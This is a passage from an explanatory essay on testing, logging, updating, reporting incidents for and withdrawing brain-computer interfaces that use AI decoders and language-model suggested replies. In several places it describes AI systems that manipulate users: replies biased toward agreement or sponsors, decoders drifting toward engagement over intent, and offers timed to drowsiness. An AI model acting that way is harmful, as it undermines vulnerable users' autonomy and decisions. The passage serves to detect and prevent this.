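A product should pass only if the whole confidence interval is within the limit. For example, a trial might find a shift of one point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 6. The best estimate is well below the five-point limit, but the interval extends above it, so the company should treat the result as inconclusive and collect more data or restrict the feature.

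A stricter limit requires a much larger trial. If each person makes one choice and the system has no influence, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each arm for an 80 percent chance of showing that the shift is below five points. With a limit of two points, it needs about 9,800. Trials of implants will rarely be this precise, but a company could still release suggested replies for casual messages while keeping them out of contracts, medical consent and political questions.

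The number of users matters too. If 300,000 headset users each made one decision, a one-percentage-point shift would change about 3,000 decisions. Among 40 implant users, it would change fewer than one on average. This justifies a stricter limit for mass-market products, although a single changed decision about medical care could be more serious than thousands of changed film choices.

Good results on one test should not offset a failure on another, so the company should not average the scores.

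A safe product will sometimes fail by chance. If each of five independent tests has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing it, the chance of at least one failure is about 23 percent. Testers should decide in advance how to repeat a failed test and should count every result. A manipulative product with a 30 percent chance of passing one test would have about a 66 percent chance of passing if the company could try three times and keep the best result.

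The company should also consider the harm of withholding a product. Someone who cannot speak might accept a small, known bias in suggested replies in exchange for much faster conversation, provided the company explains the bias and offers a version without suggestions. A shopping headset offers no comparable benefit. Revenue should not be a reason to relax a limit.

At least one person who decides on release should have no financial stake in the product and should see the full results. BCI users should also take part in the decision, because they may know which errors they can easily correct and which ones they tend to let pass. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* (Robertson, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 articles proposing ethical frameworks for neurotechnology, and none of the articles reported involving people with lived experience.

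### What to log without hoarding brain data

Many of these systems keep changing after release, so the decision to release them cannot be the last check. *From trade-offs to translation* argues that one-time consent is not enough for a device that adapts itself, and that users and clinicians need to be able to audit it and intervene over time. They can do this only if the system keeps a useful record.

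For each important action, the log should record the time, the software version, the decoded state the system used, the options it showed, what the user did next, and whether a guardian model intervened. The log usually doesn't need to include the raw brain recording.

Even this short log is sensitive, because it could reveal every time someone felt anxious. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* recommends collecting as little data as possible, processing it on the device, encrypting it, controlling access and setting strict time limits for deletion. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* adds that support staff should see only minimal indicators of a person's state, and that nobody should reuse raw EEG to judge productivity or suitability for a job. EEG embeddings need the same protection as the recordings.

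A company can check for some kinds of manipulation without receiving individual users' records. Each device could count the minutes its user was drowsy or alert and the renewal offers shown in each state, and the company would need only the totals across many users. If users are drowsy 10 percent of the time but 40 percent of the offers appear while they are drowsy, the company should investigate.

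These totals cannot show whether the decoder misread someone. To check for this, the company could pay a small panel of volunteers to share full recordings for a limited period. Other users' devices could store the last few minutes of signal and continually overwrite them unless the user chose to attach them to a complaint. Federated learning, in which devices send model updates instead of recordings, also reduces what the company collects, but *Closed-loop cognitive state control* cautions that it does not by itself prevent others from inferring private facts from the updates.

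A company with many users can continue the comparison from the trials. With users' consent, it could turn off adaptation to brain signals for a random 1 percent of them and compare their choices with everyone else's. With 300,000 users making one choice each, this would usually detect a shift of about 2.6 percentage points. The company should rotate people through the comparison group and leave out anyone who needs the feature to communicate.

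### Retesting after updates

A small software change can alter how a system influences its users, but repeating every test after every update would be impractical. The company can instead choose tests based on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New language model, prompt or weight | Directional errors and the content of suggested replies |
| New decoder, or months of automatic retraining | Private facts, directional errors and tampering |
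| New reward or new training data from users | Simulated users, followed by a trial with people if behaviour changes |
| New advertiser, sponsor or paid feature | The same requests with different decoded states, then a trial |
| New sensor or stimulation setting | Private facts and tampering for a sensor; choices with stimulation on and off for a new setting |

If an implant uses another company's language model, an update to that model could change the replies the implant suggests, even if the implant maker's own engineers change nothing. The maker's contract should let it keep using a tested version until it has checked the new one. Connecting earphones that are already on sale to a chatbot should count as releasing a new product, because the update creates a way to influence people that the original tests did not cover.

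Testers should compare each update with both the version that originally passed and the one just before it. If the company allows every update to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could make the system ten points worse without any of them failing.

If a decoder retrains itself, the company can save a copy every month and run each copy on the same set of agreed messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose monitoring for drift towards interpretations that raise engagement instead of matching what users intend. The agreed messages can reveal some of this drift, but users' brain signals also change, so testers need new recordings from time to time.

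### Reporting incidents

Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to regulators. A message that turned a refusal into an acceptance may not look like an injury, and the maker of a consumer headset may have no obvious place to report it. Companies should therefore define manipulation incidents in their own procedures before release. These could include repeatedly favouring a sponsor, starting an action before the user had decided, or changing the guardian's rules without authorisation.

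Reports should come from several sources, because users may not notice that the system is influencing them. Carers may see that someone has started agreeing to everything, and a clinician may notice new spending after a change in stimulation. Users also need a way to complain that doesn't go through the software they suspect.

Each report should include the software version, what happened, and who could have benefited. With the user's permission, the company should save the relevant log before it is due to be deleted. It should then check whether other users had the same experience and warn other manufacturers if the fault is in a shared component. If 20 users report the same wrong word after one update, the company should urgently find out why, even though a single wrong word may be noise.

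The company also needs to decide in advance which incidents will lead it to pause a feature. Pausing targeted offers does the user very little harm, so a credible report should be enough. Stopping a speech decoder could leave someone unable to call for help, so the company should first restrict the affected function and provide another way to communicate while it investigates.

### Withdrawing a device that people depend on

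Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe how Patient R lost her seizure-prediction implant after the company behind it collapsed, and later sued for loss of identity and autonomy. A company that finds an implant is manipulating patients could cause a similar loss by shutting it down, though Patient R's case did not involve manipulation. Robertson and colleagues found concern in the literature about trial participants left relying on obsolete, unsupported devices.

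A software problem rarely requires surgery. If suggested replies favour agreement, the company can turn them off, restore an earlier version or require confirmation for important messages. The company should tell users what it found and let them choose between these options through a channel that the faulty software does not control. If the basic decoder is unsafe, the company should whenever possible provide a replacement, such as eye tracking, before switching the decoder off.

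A company's ownership of an implant can make withdrawal harder. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues question whether a company should keep property rights over an implant that has become part of someone's body, and mention fears of monthly subscriptions for brain functions. A company that controls the software could press users to accept a manipulative feature by making it a condition of continued service. To prevent this, the contract should guarantee basic functions and security repairs even if the user refuses every optional feature.

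The company should set aside money for maintenance, replacement parts and, if the user wants it, removal of the implant. It should also arrange for another organisation to take over the software and technical documents if the company closes. Before release, testers can disconnect the device from the company's servers and check that the user can still communicate, turn off stimulation and reach a doctor.
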